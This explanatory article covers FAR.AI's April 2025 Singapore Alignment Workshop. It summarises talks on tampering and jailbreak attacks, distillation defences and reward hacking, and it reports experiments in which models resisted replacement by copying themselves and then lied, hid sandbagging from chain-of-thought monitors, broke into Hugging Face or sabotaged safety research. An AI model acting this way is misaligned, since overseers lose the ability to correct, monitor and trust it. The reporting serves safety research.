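# FAR.AI's Singapore Alignment Workshop of April 2025

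## How the workshop was organised and who took part

The Singapore Alignment Workshop was a one-day meeting of researchers who work on making advanced AI systems safe. It took place on 23 April 2025, the day before the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) opened in the same city. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit from Berkeley, California, ran it as the fifth in a series of invitation-based meetings. Over 150 people from universities, companies and governments attended, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, a recap FAR.AI's staff published six weeks later.

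### Alignment, misuse and how a model is trained

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of the difficulty is that a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

Researchers in the field distinguish between misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm, such as helping with a cyberattack, and misalignment, in which the model itself pursues the wrong thing, even if nobody intends harm. The two call for different defences, since teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against misuse but does little against misalignment. One of the Singapore talks, *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025), described a misaligned model that refused most harmful requests yet gave hostile answers to innocent questions.

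Much of the day's discussion assumed some knowledge of how developers build language models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of human writing through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time it predicts wrongly. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, often examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying example answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the scores come from people's judgments of which answer is better, the method is called reinforcement learning from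 human feedback (RLHF).

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave the keynote, compared the usual way of training a model to training an actor, who learns first to imitate people (pretraining) and then to please them (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Brown (2025), in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, contrasted the older approach, a capable pretrained model with some fine-tuning and RLHF, with newer "reasoning models" that go through far more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, so the more a developer relies on it, the more it matters whether the model can earn a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

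### FAR.AI and the series

FAR.AI began work in July 2022 under Adam Gleave, its chief executive. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), by the end of 2023 it had about a dozen staff, who did safety research, ran a coworking space in Berkeley called FAR.Labs, and worked on field-building, which means increasing the number, skill and cooperation of people in a research field. The workshops are part of FAR.AI's field-building.

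Researchers from the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and from Cambridge and New York University, organised the first workshop in the series in February 2023, according to *alignment workshop talks*, a post on the Alignment Forum. FAR.AI began hosting the series with the second workshop, in New Orleans that December. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports that it had 149 participants, a keynote, 12 further presentations and 25 lightning talks of about five minutes each.

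Five of the eight workshops so far have taken place in the same city and week as a big machine-learning conference. Thousands of people travel to each of the field's three leading general conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, where researchers present peer-reviewed papers. Holding a workshop the day before one of these conferences can attract researchers who might not travel overseas for a single day on alignment.

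The dates and places below come from FAR.AI's list, *Past Events*. The table's information on attendance comes from FAR.AI's page for each meeting: *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*; Tan, for New Orleans; *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024); Tan's *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), for Santa Cruz; the Singapore recap; *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025); *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026); and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

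| Date | Place | Attached conference | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | none named | 80 |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | 149 |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | ICML | 129 |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | none named | 160 |
| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | over 150 |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | over 300 |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | none named | over 200 |
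| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | nearly 200 |

Singapore was the first of these workshops in Asia and the only one so far held alongside ICLR. It was about the size of the Santa Cruz workshop six months earlier and half the size of the one in San Diego at the end of the same year. All the figures come from FAR.AI, the organiser, which can be loose with totals, so "over 150" for Singapore is best read as a rough size. *What's New at FAR.AI*, for example, gives "more than 160" researchers for FAR.AI's 2023 field-building events in one paragraph and "around 150" participants for its two workshops that year in another.

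### The programme, and how many talks there were

Bengio gave his keynote early in the day and took questions from the audience afterwards. FAR.AI's staff group the other full-length talks into three sessions. One had three talks on robustness, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack. Another had four on mitigations, control and security. The closing session had three "updates", two of them on the plans of OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Full-length talks could still be short; the transcript of Brown's comes to under ten minutes of speech. The lightning talks ran between the sessions, in a governance block, a morning block and an afternoon block.

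The workshop also included office hours, a university term for a set time when anyone can come and ask a teacher questions. The recap has no detail on who held them or what they covered.

FAR.AI's recap gives a total of "over 40 presentations across technical sessions, office hours, and lightning talks", including twenty lightning talks, but it describes only 30 talks, 19 of them lightning talks. Office hours are the likeliest explanation for most of the gap, since a handful of sessions with individual speakers would bring the total past 40. In *Building Bridges*, a later piece in FAR.AI's newsletter, Gleave (2025) left out the breakdown by type of session and wrote of "more than 40 presentations on critical vulnerabilities". That description does not fit the programme, in which one speaker explained how the EU's AI Act applies to AI agents and another presented a leaderboard of models' values.

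According to FAR.AI's page on the series, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, "more than 20 researchers" gave lightning talks. The same page places the Singapore workshop just before NeurIPS 2025, which took place more than seven months later, so it is a poor source for settling the disagreement between other sources.

The event page, *Singapore Alignment Workshop*, links to 29 recordings, which can be used to check the recap. They match the talks in the recap one for one, except that there is no recording of Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI, who spoke in the closing session on his company's plan for managing severe risks. The recap is therefore the only account FAR.AI offers of what he said. Since his talk took place without a recording appearing on the page, it is quite possible that there was also a twentieth lightning talk that appears in neither the recordings nor the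 recap.

At least one talk is missing from both lists. Bengio told the audience that they had "seen a version of that figure already" and that his way of dividing up the risks resembled what they had just heard, so someone must have spoken before his talk, which the recap calls the opening keynote. The most likely speaker is Gleave, who gave the opening remarks in San Diego and the opening talk in London. The day therefore had at least 31 talks. A total above 40 is believable only if it includes the office hours.

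The event page also dates 17 of the recordings 22 April and 12 of them 23 April, which could mislead a reader into thinking that the workshop lasted two days. This is almost certainly a fault of the website. The keynote, the governance block and the morning lightning talks are dated the 22nd and the afternoon lightning talks the 23rd, as would happen if software had converted Singapore times to American ones. A morning in Singapore is still the previous evening in California. FAR.AI's page for the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* also dates its sessions a day early.

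The Large Model Safety Workshop, another meeting on the same subject, also took place in Singapore on 23 April. One attendee's notes, *lmxsafety 25*, list nine speakers there, including Bengio, who spoke at both events. A report of Bengio speaking about AI safety in Singapore that day may concern either one.

The recordings are better evidence of a speaker's views than the recap is. For example, the recap mentions that Brown was standing in for an absent colleague at OpenAI, Stephen McAleer, but then presents the talk's argument as Brown's own. In the transcript, Brown says at the start that the slides are McAleer's and that he disagrees with some of them, and he later points out where.

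### Who was there

FAR.AI's pages on the workshop list the four members of the programme committee and the 30 speakers, but have no full list of attendees. Even if all four committee members came, these two groups made up fewer than a quarter of the people at the workshop.

The committee consisted of Diyi Yang, an assistant professor at Stanford University; Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a professor at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India; Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Gleave. None of them worked at an institution in Singapore.

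For eleven of the speakers there is a record from the time of where they worked, either in the recap or in their own words on stage:

- Five were at universities or university institutes: Bengio at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal; Siva Reddy at McGill University and Mila; Stephen Casper at MIT; Cassidy Laidlaw at the University of California, Berkeley; and Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.
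- Three worked for AI companies. Brown and Heidecke were at OpenAI, and Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, introduced herself as a research scientist at DeepMind.
- Martín Soto and Jacob Pfau came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, described its alignment team as new.
- One came from an advocacy group: Brakel (2025), in *The White House AI Action Plan*, spoke as policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

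The workshop did draw on academia, industry and government, at least for its speakers. Six of the eleven came from American institutions, three from British ones and two from Canadian ones.

FAR.AI's newsletter advertised "bringing our Alignment Workshop to Asia", and the workshop did take place there, but none of the eleven people whose institutions the recap gives worked at an Asian one. It is harder to tell whether the move gave researchers from Asian institutions a larger part, because the eleven are a skewed sample. The recap mostly gives institutions for people who gave full-length talks and lists the lightning speakers by name alone. Nine of the eleven gave full-length talks, and all nine worked in North America or Britain. The other two full-length speakers, Zico Kolter and Owain Evans, are listed without an institution.

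Speakers based in Asia seem to have given mainly lightning talks. Tianwei Zhang spoke about the Singapore AI Safety Institute's work on testing generative models. Yinpeng Dong was at Tsinghua University in Beijing when he spoke at the Seoul workshop in July 2026, and may well have been there the year before. FAR.AI's later recaps list two other lightning speakers, Adam Kalai at OpenAI in December 2025 and Alan Chan at GovAI, a British research centre, in July 2026. People in this field change jobs often, so these later affiliations can't be used to count Dong, Kalai or Chan for April 2025. That leaves 16 speakers without a recorded employer, 14 of them lightning speakers, so Asia's share of the programme can't be calculated reliably. As far as the record shows, the longer slots went to people from countries where the series had already been running, or from countries with close ties to them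 in the field.

Little information is available about the audience. Evans mentioned that two colleagues were in the room, "Martin", presumably Soto, and "James", who had run new experiments for the talk. James is probably James Chua, an alignment researcher at Truthful AI in Berkeley who, according to the event listing *The One About Evals & Paradigms*, also spends time at the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The people who asked Bengio questions are not named in the transcript.

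## Talks on misuse, security and regulation

### What someone could get a model to do

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities by trying many prompts and looking at the answers. Stephen Casper, who spoke in the robustness session, thinks such tests reveal too little about the worst that a determined person could get out of a model. A harmful answer shows that the model can do at least that much, but testers who find none may have missed one, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than particles in the known universe. Casper proposes adding tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

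Anyone can tamper with an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights, so for these models the test imitates a real threat. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers, so tampering with one is more like a stress test, which exposes the model to harsher conditions than it should ever face.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove the model's knowledge of biology with dangerous uses and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. They measured this knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing would score about 25%. They saved each method's model at eight points during training and added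 one that another group had released, for a total of 65 models. Then they ran 11 attacks, five through prompts and six through tampering.

The most successful unlearning method, representation rerouting, lowered the score to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

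On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning drew out at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attacks, which the researchers working on the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the models. For every unlearning method that left the model useful, 16 or fewer training steps restored most of what the method had removed.

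Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a conservative estimate, which prompts alone can't provide. The five exceptions show that it isn't a true upper bound. The 65 models are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs on the same small model.

FAR.AI's recap, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, adds that when tampering fails, most other attacks fail too, and concludes that resistance to tampering is a natural step towards general robustness. The experiments provide few cases for testing this because tampering rarely failed. Only one method resisted most of the fine-tuning, and its models could barely write fluent text.

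In early 2026, researchers still did not know whether a model could be both useful and hard to tamper with. They had proposed dozens of defences, according to *TamperBench* (2026), but safeguards were still fragile. The paper provides a common set of attacks and measurements for comparing defences.

### Jailbreaks

Siva Reddy surveyed jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. According to the recap, he found that models trained to copy good answers were more vulnerable to "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, than models trained on people's preferences between answers. Models were also more vulnerable when they acted as agents, carrying out tasks instead of just answering questions. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, was easy to jailbreak and good at jailbreaking other models. In lightning talks on similar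 topics, Weiyan Shi used human persuasion techniques on models, Sravanti Addepalli got past safeguards by rewording requests, and Baoyuan Wu showed that an attacker can make a reasoning model skip its reasoning and answer wrongly.

Closed models have become harder to jailbreak since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a similar set whose prompts came from attacks designed to beat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. However, half of the prompts in that set came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, and Astra still refused at high rates, which is decent evidence that the improvement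 carries over to new attacks.

Better refusal training doesn't prevent misuse of open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *TamperBench* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that safeguards block in a closed model could be available without safeguards in an open-weight model within a year.

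### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can reduce the value of a company's model weights considerably, even if the company keeps them secret. It involves training a "student" model on text generated by a stronger "teacher" model. This costs far less than training an equally good model from scratch, and it works especially well when the teacher's text includes its reasoning. The student often doesn't acquire the teacher's resistance to jailbreaks, so distillation can be a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

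Zico Kolter presented a defence called antidistillation sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, adjust the probabilities before the draw, to favour tokens that would be bad for a student to learn from. The method has four steps:

1. The company doesn't know what student a copier will use, so it takes a small model as a stand-in. It also chooses a task to protect, such as solving maths problems.
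2. It works out, once, which small change to the stand-in's weights would most increase its errors on that task, and makes a second copy with that change.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the company runs both copies. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original does, then training on that token would tend to push a student in the same bad direction.
4. The company adds this difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the teacher's own score for the token, and draws from the adjusted scores.

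As a formula, the score of a candidate token $x$ is

$$\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda \cdot \frac{\log p_{P'}(x) - \log p_P(x)}{\epsilon}$$

where $p_T$, $p_P$ and $p_{P'}$ are the probabilities from the teacher, the stand-in and the worsened copy. The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the teacher's choices are, $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. With $\lambda$ at zero the teacher writes as usual. The second term approximates how much the stand-in's error would grow after one training step on $x$. Calculating that directly would take a separate training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, whereas the shortcut takes two runs of a small model.

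The defence makes the teacher's answers worse because it sometimes passes over the best token. In experiments on maths problems, the teacher could still get 70% right while its text made the student perform worse than with no distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The student was a different make of model from the stand-in, so the method doesn't depend on guessing the copier's model correctly.

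*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher. The recap calls the method "not yet practical" without giving a reason, but this trade-off is probably a large part of it. Few companies would make their product that much worse for paying customers to hinder copiers, and Savani and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. The protection may also not last, since *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such defences fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

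### Measuring how well AI agents can break into software

Daniel Kang presented CVE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can attack real web applications. The name comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of software flaws. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, rebuilt 40 applications with flaws rated critical and ran each one in an isolated environment. To confirm that each flaw was present, they also reproduced a working attack, which typically took 5 to 24 hours of work per application.

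The agent can succeed in any of eight ways: taking the site offline, reading its files, creating a file on its server, reading its database, changing its database, logging in as the administrator, raising an ordinary user's privileges, or making the server contact a forbidden address. A grading program runs alongside each application and checks for these outcomes, for example by testing whether the site still responds or whether a database table has changed.

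The recap gives a success rate of 10% on "zero-day" flaws, compared with over 50% on earlier benchmarks. A zero-day is normally a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, but the flaws in CVE-Bench had all been public since May or June 2024. In its zero-day setting, the agent gets no description of the flaw. One version of the paper gives 13%, a difference of about one application in 40. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

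Kang's conclusion that agents struggle in realistic settings was out of date within a year. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which includes a history of the benchmark's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90% in the zero-day setting by February 2026. That figure should be read with some caution, because OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks and used version 1.0 of the benchmark, which had faulty graders. One grader counted a database attack as successful if the right command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. Another could pass an agent that contacted the forbidden address itself instead of getting the server to do it. A later audit, in which Kang took part, found that the first fault could overstate performance by 32.5%.

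*CyberEvolver* reports a best result of 37.5% on a corrected version for agents built on open-weight models. The models, methods and graders all differ, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 37.5% and 90% comes from the faults.

OpenAI still runs CVE-Bench, but now mainly to check how consistently a model succeeds. In the GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, OpenAI reports that its own security experts consider the vulnerabilities it tests "relatively straightforward". OpenAI found only a slight improvement with GPT-5.6 that July.

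Harder tests now give a better idea of what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours to break through, and the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, which makes it easier than many real targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra found and used two real zero-days.

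### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Johannes Heidecke presented OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide how much protection a model with such abilities needs. The framework covers biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

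No OpenAI model had reached the High or Critical cybersecurity level when Heidecke spoke. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first that the company treated as High, in February 2026, and on 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model two days after the rating, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did, even though this meant delays. But OpenAI judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and the framework gave no outsider the final decision on Astra.

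Chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the measures Heidecke named, has become less reliable. It means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, to catch bad intentions early. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can hide its reasoning but not whether it would choose to.

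### Rules from outside the companies

The five lightning talks on governance dealt with what people outside the AI companies could do. Two concerned governments. Robin Staes-Polet explained how the EU's AI Act covers AI agents. According to the recap, Mark Brakel described how large AI companies resist regulation. The event page, *Singapore Alignment Workshop*, lists his talk as "The White House AI Action Plan". The White House was drafting that plan at the time and published it in July 2025, so he was presumably talking about the companies' attempts to influence it.

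Shayne Longpre's talk, "In-House Evaluation is Not Enough", proposed a framework for responsible disclosure, which would give outsiders an orderly way to report flaws in AI systems before anyone exploits them. Some of this now exists in a limited form. OpenAI has a round-the-clock programme for responding to newly found jailbreaks and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested GPT-5.5 before its release, but such testing is by invitation and the developer controls the access. According to OpenAI, the British institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its tests of how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent.

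The other two speakers assumed that some failures will happen anyway. Alan Chan proposed "agent infrastructure" for handling failures by imperfectly aligned agents, and Tegan Maharaj advocated planning for disasters. A failure of roughly this kind happened in July 2026, when agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring.

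## Talks on misalignment and how to show that a system is safe

### An AI without goals

Nobody told the agents that broke into Hugging Face to attack it. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in that year's incidents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". His Singapore keynote, more than a year earlier, was about why agents might behave this way and how to build an AI that wouldn't.

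He then gave evidence from controlled experiments. In one, by the safety organisation Apollo Research, a model found in its files that a new version was about to replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version, ran the command, and pretended not to know what had happened when a person asked. Bengio said models behave this way because surviving makes a system more likely to achieve almost any goal. Models may also learn self-preservation from the human writing they are trained on.

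Bengio argued that an AI can cause a catastrophe only if it has both the ability and the intention to do so. A careless mistake might kill someone, he said, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long time. He doubts that anyone will stop AI from becoming more capable, so he wants to work on intention. Since every scenario in which people lose control involves an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals, he proposes building a very capable AI that isn't an agent, which he calls Scientist AI.

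*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI as a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training data would also differ from that of an ordinary language model. An ordinary model trained on "I agree with you" learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would record only that somebody said this, then try to infer the reason. The speaker might agree, or might be in a job interview and want the job.

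Scientist AI's most urgent use would be as a monitor. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is above a limit set by people. Bengio thinks a weak monitor would eventually lose to a strong agent, while a monitor made from another strong agent might deceive people. A pure predictor could be strong without any reason to deceive.

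An audience member asked whether a superintelligent system wouldn't naturally become an agent. "Not naturally," Bengio answered. People could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how to achieve something, but that would be their decision. It also wouldn't be difficult, since they could carry out the suggested step, feed the result back in, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and want security measures and laws to prevent it. The design is therefore meant to stop people losing control by accident, and offers much less protection against misuse.

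The reply leaves open whether training could produce a hidden agent by accident. A predictor can also influence events without anyone asking it to, for example if its election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world, and would ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist. The objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. Any real system would stop short of the solution, and the argument gives little information about how such a system would behave.

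LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, launched in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Canada and Germany have since given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). By July 2026 it had a formal safety case for a non-agentic monitor, Digital Journal reports in *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

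Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor could become a capable agent and stay safe, which would help because most customers want agents. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of a podcast interview, mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late. Timing looks like the bigger problem, because a monitor has to understand an action's consequences about as well as the agent does. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading companies on a much smaller budget.

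### Bad behaviour that spreads

Bengio worries that training can give a model intentions that nobody chose. Evans described a simple way to make this happen. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a beginner asks for simple Python code and gets code with a security flaw, without any warning. They then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to code, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. It sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice.

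The researchers trained three other models for comparison:

- One learned from secure code and showed no misalignment.
- One learned from insecure code that the user had asked for, with a reason such as teaching. It showed essentially none either, so flawed code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. It matters that the code could harm a user who doesn't know about the flaw.
- One learned to accept harmful requests, as a jailbroken model does. It also gave almost no misaligned answers to the neutral questions, whereas the insecure-code model did so while still refusing most harmful requests.

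Even the insecure-code model often gave normal answers. Evans called GPT-4o "somewhat inconsistent" and said the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at a substantially higher rate. The rate also rose when the researchers formatted a question to resemble the training examples. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were more misaligned in this format than models trained as assistants, so RLHF can't be the cause of the misalignment.

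Other data had the same effect, including bad medical advice and lists of numbers with associations such as 666 and 911. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger in the prompt, its other misaligned behaviour also appeared only with the trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger could easily test such a model and find nothing wrong.

Evans tentatively suggests that a malicious assistant is likely to write insecure code and a helpful one is not, so each training step can make the insecure code more likely by making the assistant slightly more malicious. An assistant that was malicious only when coding would fit the training data equally well, but the data contain no examples of good behaviour outside coding that would prevent the malice from spreading.

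Later work mostly fits this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. Evans told 80,000 Hours in an interview that researchers had seen models describe a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning, and had found a kind of internal knob for turning evil up or down.

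He also described a more worrying case from Anthropic, in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. When researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but they all use reinforcement learning, during which a model can learn that cheating earns a high score.

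### Reward hacking

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. A system scores well on the measure it is trained on but fails at the goal the measure stands for. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) began with a boat-racing game in which the AI never finished a lap and instead collected points by repeatedly crashing into a wall.

Such cases are easy to recognise but hard to define. A definition has to specify what makes a measure reasonable, because bad results from a measure that had nothing to do with the goal wouldn't count as hacking. It also has to specify how bad the results must be, since no measure is perfect.

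*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy to define both a reasonable proxy reward and reward hacking. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy represents the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind. A proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Hacking happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

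For example, a designer of self-driving cars might want short journeys for everyone and use average speed as the proxy. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But in a simulator, cars trained on this proxy learned to block the ramps onto a motorway. This sped up traffic on the motorway, but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

A made-up version with a single decision shows how the definition works:

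| Action | Share under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive hesitantly | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Drive smoothly | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Block the ramp | 1% | 2 | −2 |

The reference policy averages 0.51 in proxy reward and 0.47 in true reward. The correlation between the two is 0.73 because drivers rarely block the ramp. A policy trained on the proxy alone would always block it, raising the proxy reward to 2 and lowering the true reward to −2. This counts as hacking because the true reward falls below the reference policy's 0.47.

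To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The system maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the policy's average proxy reward, $r$ is the correlation, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The two $\mu$ terms are the distributions of situations and actions under the new policy and the reference policy. In the example, $\chi^2$ is calculated by squaring each action's new share, dividing by its old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1. The penalty is therefore very large when the new policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does.

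In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.36. Always blocking the ramp gives a $\chi^2$ of 99 and a score of about −1.5, while the reference policy scores 0.51. The best possible score, about 0.68, comes from driving smoothly 95% of the time and blocking the ramp the other 5%. The true reward is then 0.85, much better than before, even though the cars block the ramp five times as often. The penalty protects the overall result but doesn't rule out individual bad actions.

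Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy's penalised score is higher than the reference policy's, its true reward is higher too. But the right penalty weight $\lambda$ depends on how strongly the proxy reward correlates with the true reward, which the designer can't measure.

RLHF usually already has a penalty, but it compares the two policies' choices at each step and uses a milder measure called KL divergence. Small changes can add up over a long task. In a diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy but left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The new penalty would catch this because it also compares the situations the policies lead to.

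The experiments covered five tasks. The proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns in a pandemic simulator and put too much weight on the price of insulin in a diabetes simulator. In a simple grid world, a robot could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table shows the true reward (higher is better).

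| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The new penalty clearly helps in the diabetes simulator and the grid world. For the chatbot, its lead over the usual penalty is smaller than the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence that the new penalty works better for language models. Each result uses the best penalty strength for that case, which would be harder for a developer to find without access to the true reward. The method may matter more for AI agents that work through many steps, but the experiments didn't test any agents built on language models.

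*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a paper by other researchers, uses the definition to prove that a method for correcting proxy rewards prevents reward hacking in this sense.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked. In the lightning talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) explained that DPO is equivalent to full RLHF only if the model can change the probability of every answer independently. Real models have too few weights for this, so making one answer more likely also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives the example of three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single weight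 that raises the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer's probability. Raising it from 33% to 51% would cut the second answer's from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 2 to 1.88, even with perfectly accurate rankings. Adding extra variables to the training objective largely avoids the problem. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, training a small Llama model on general preference data raised its score from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with the corrected method.

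### Overseeing models that are hard to check

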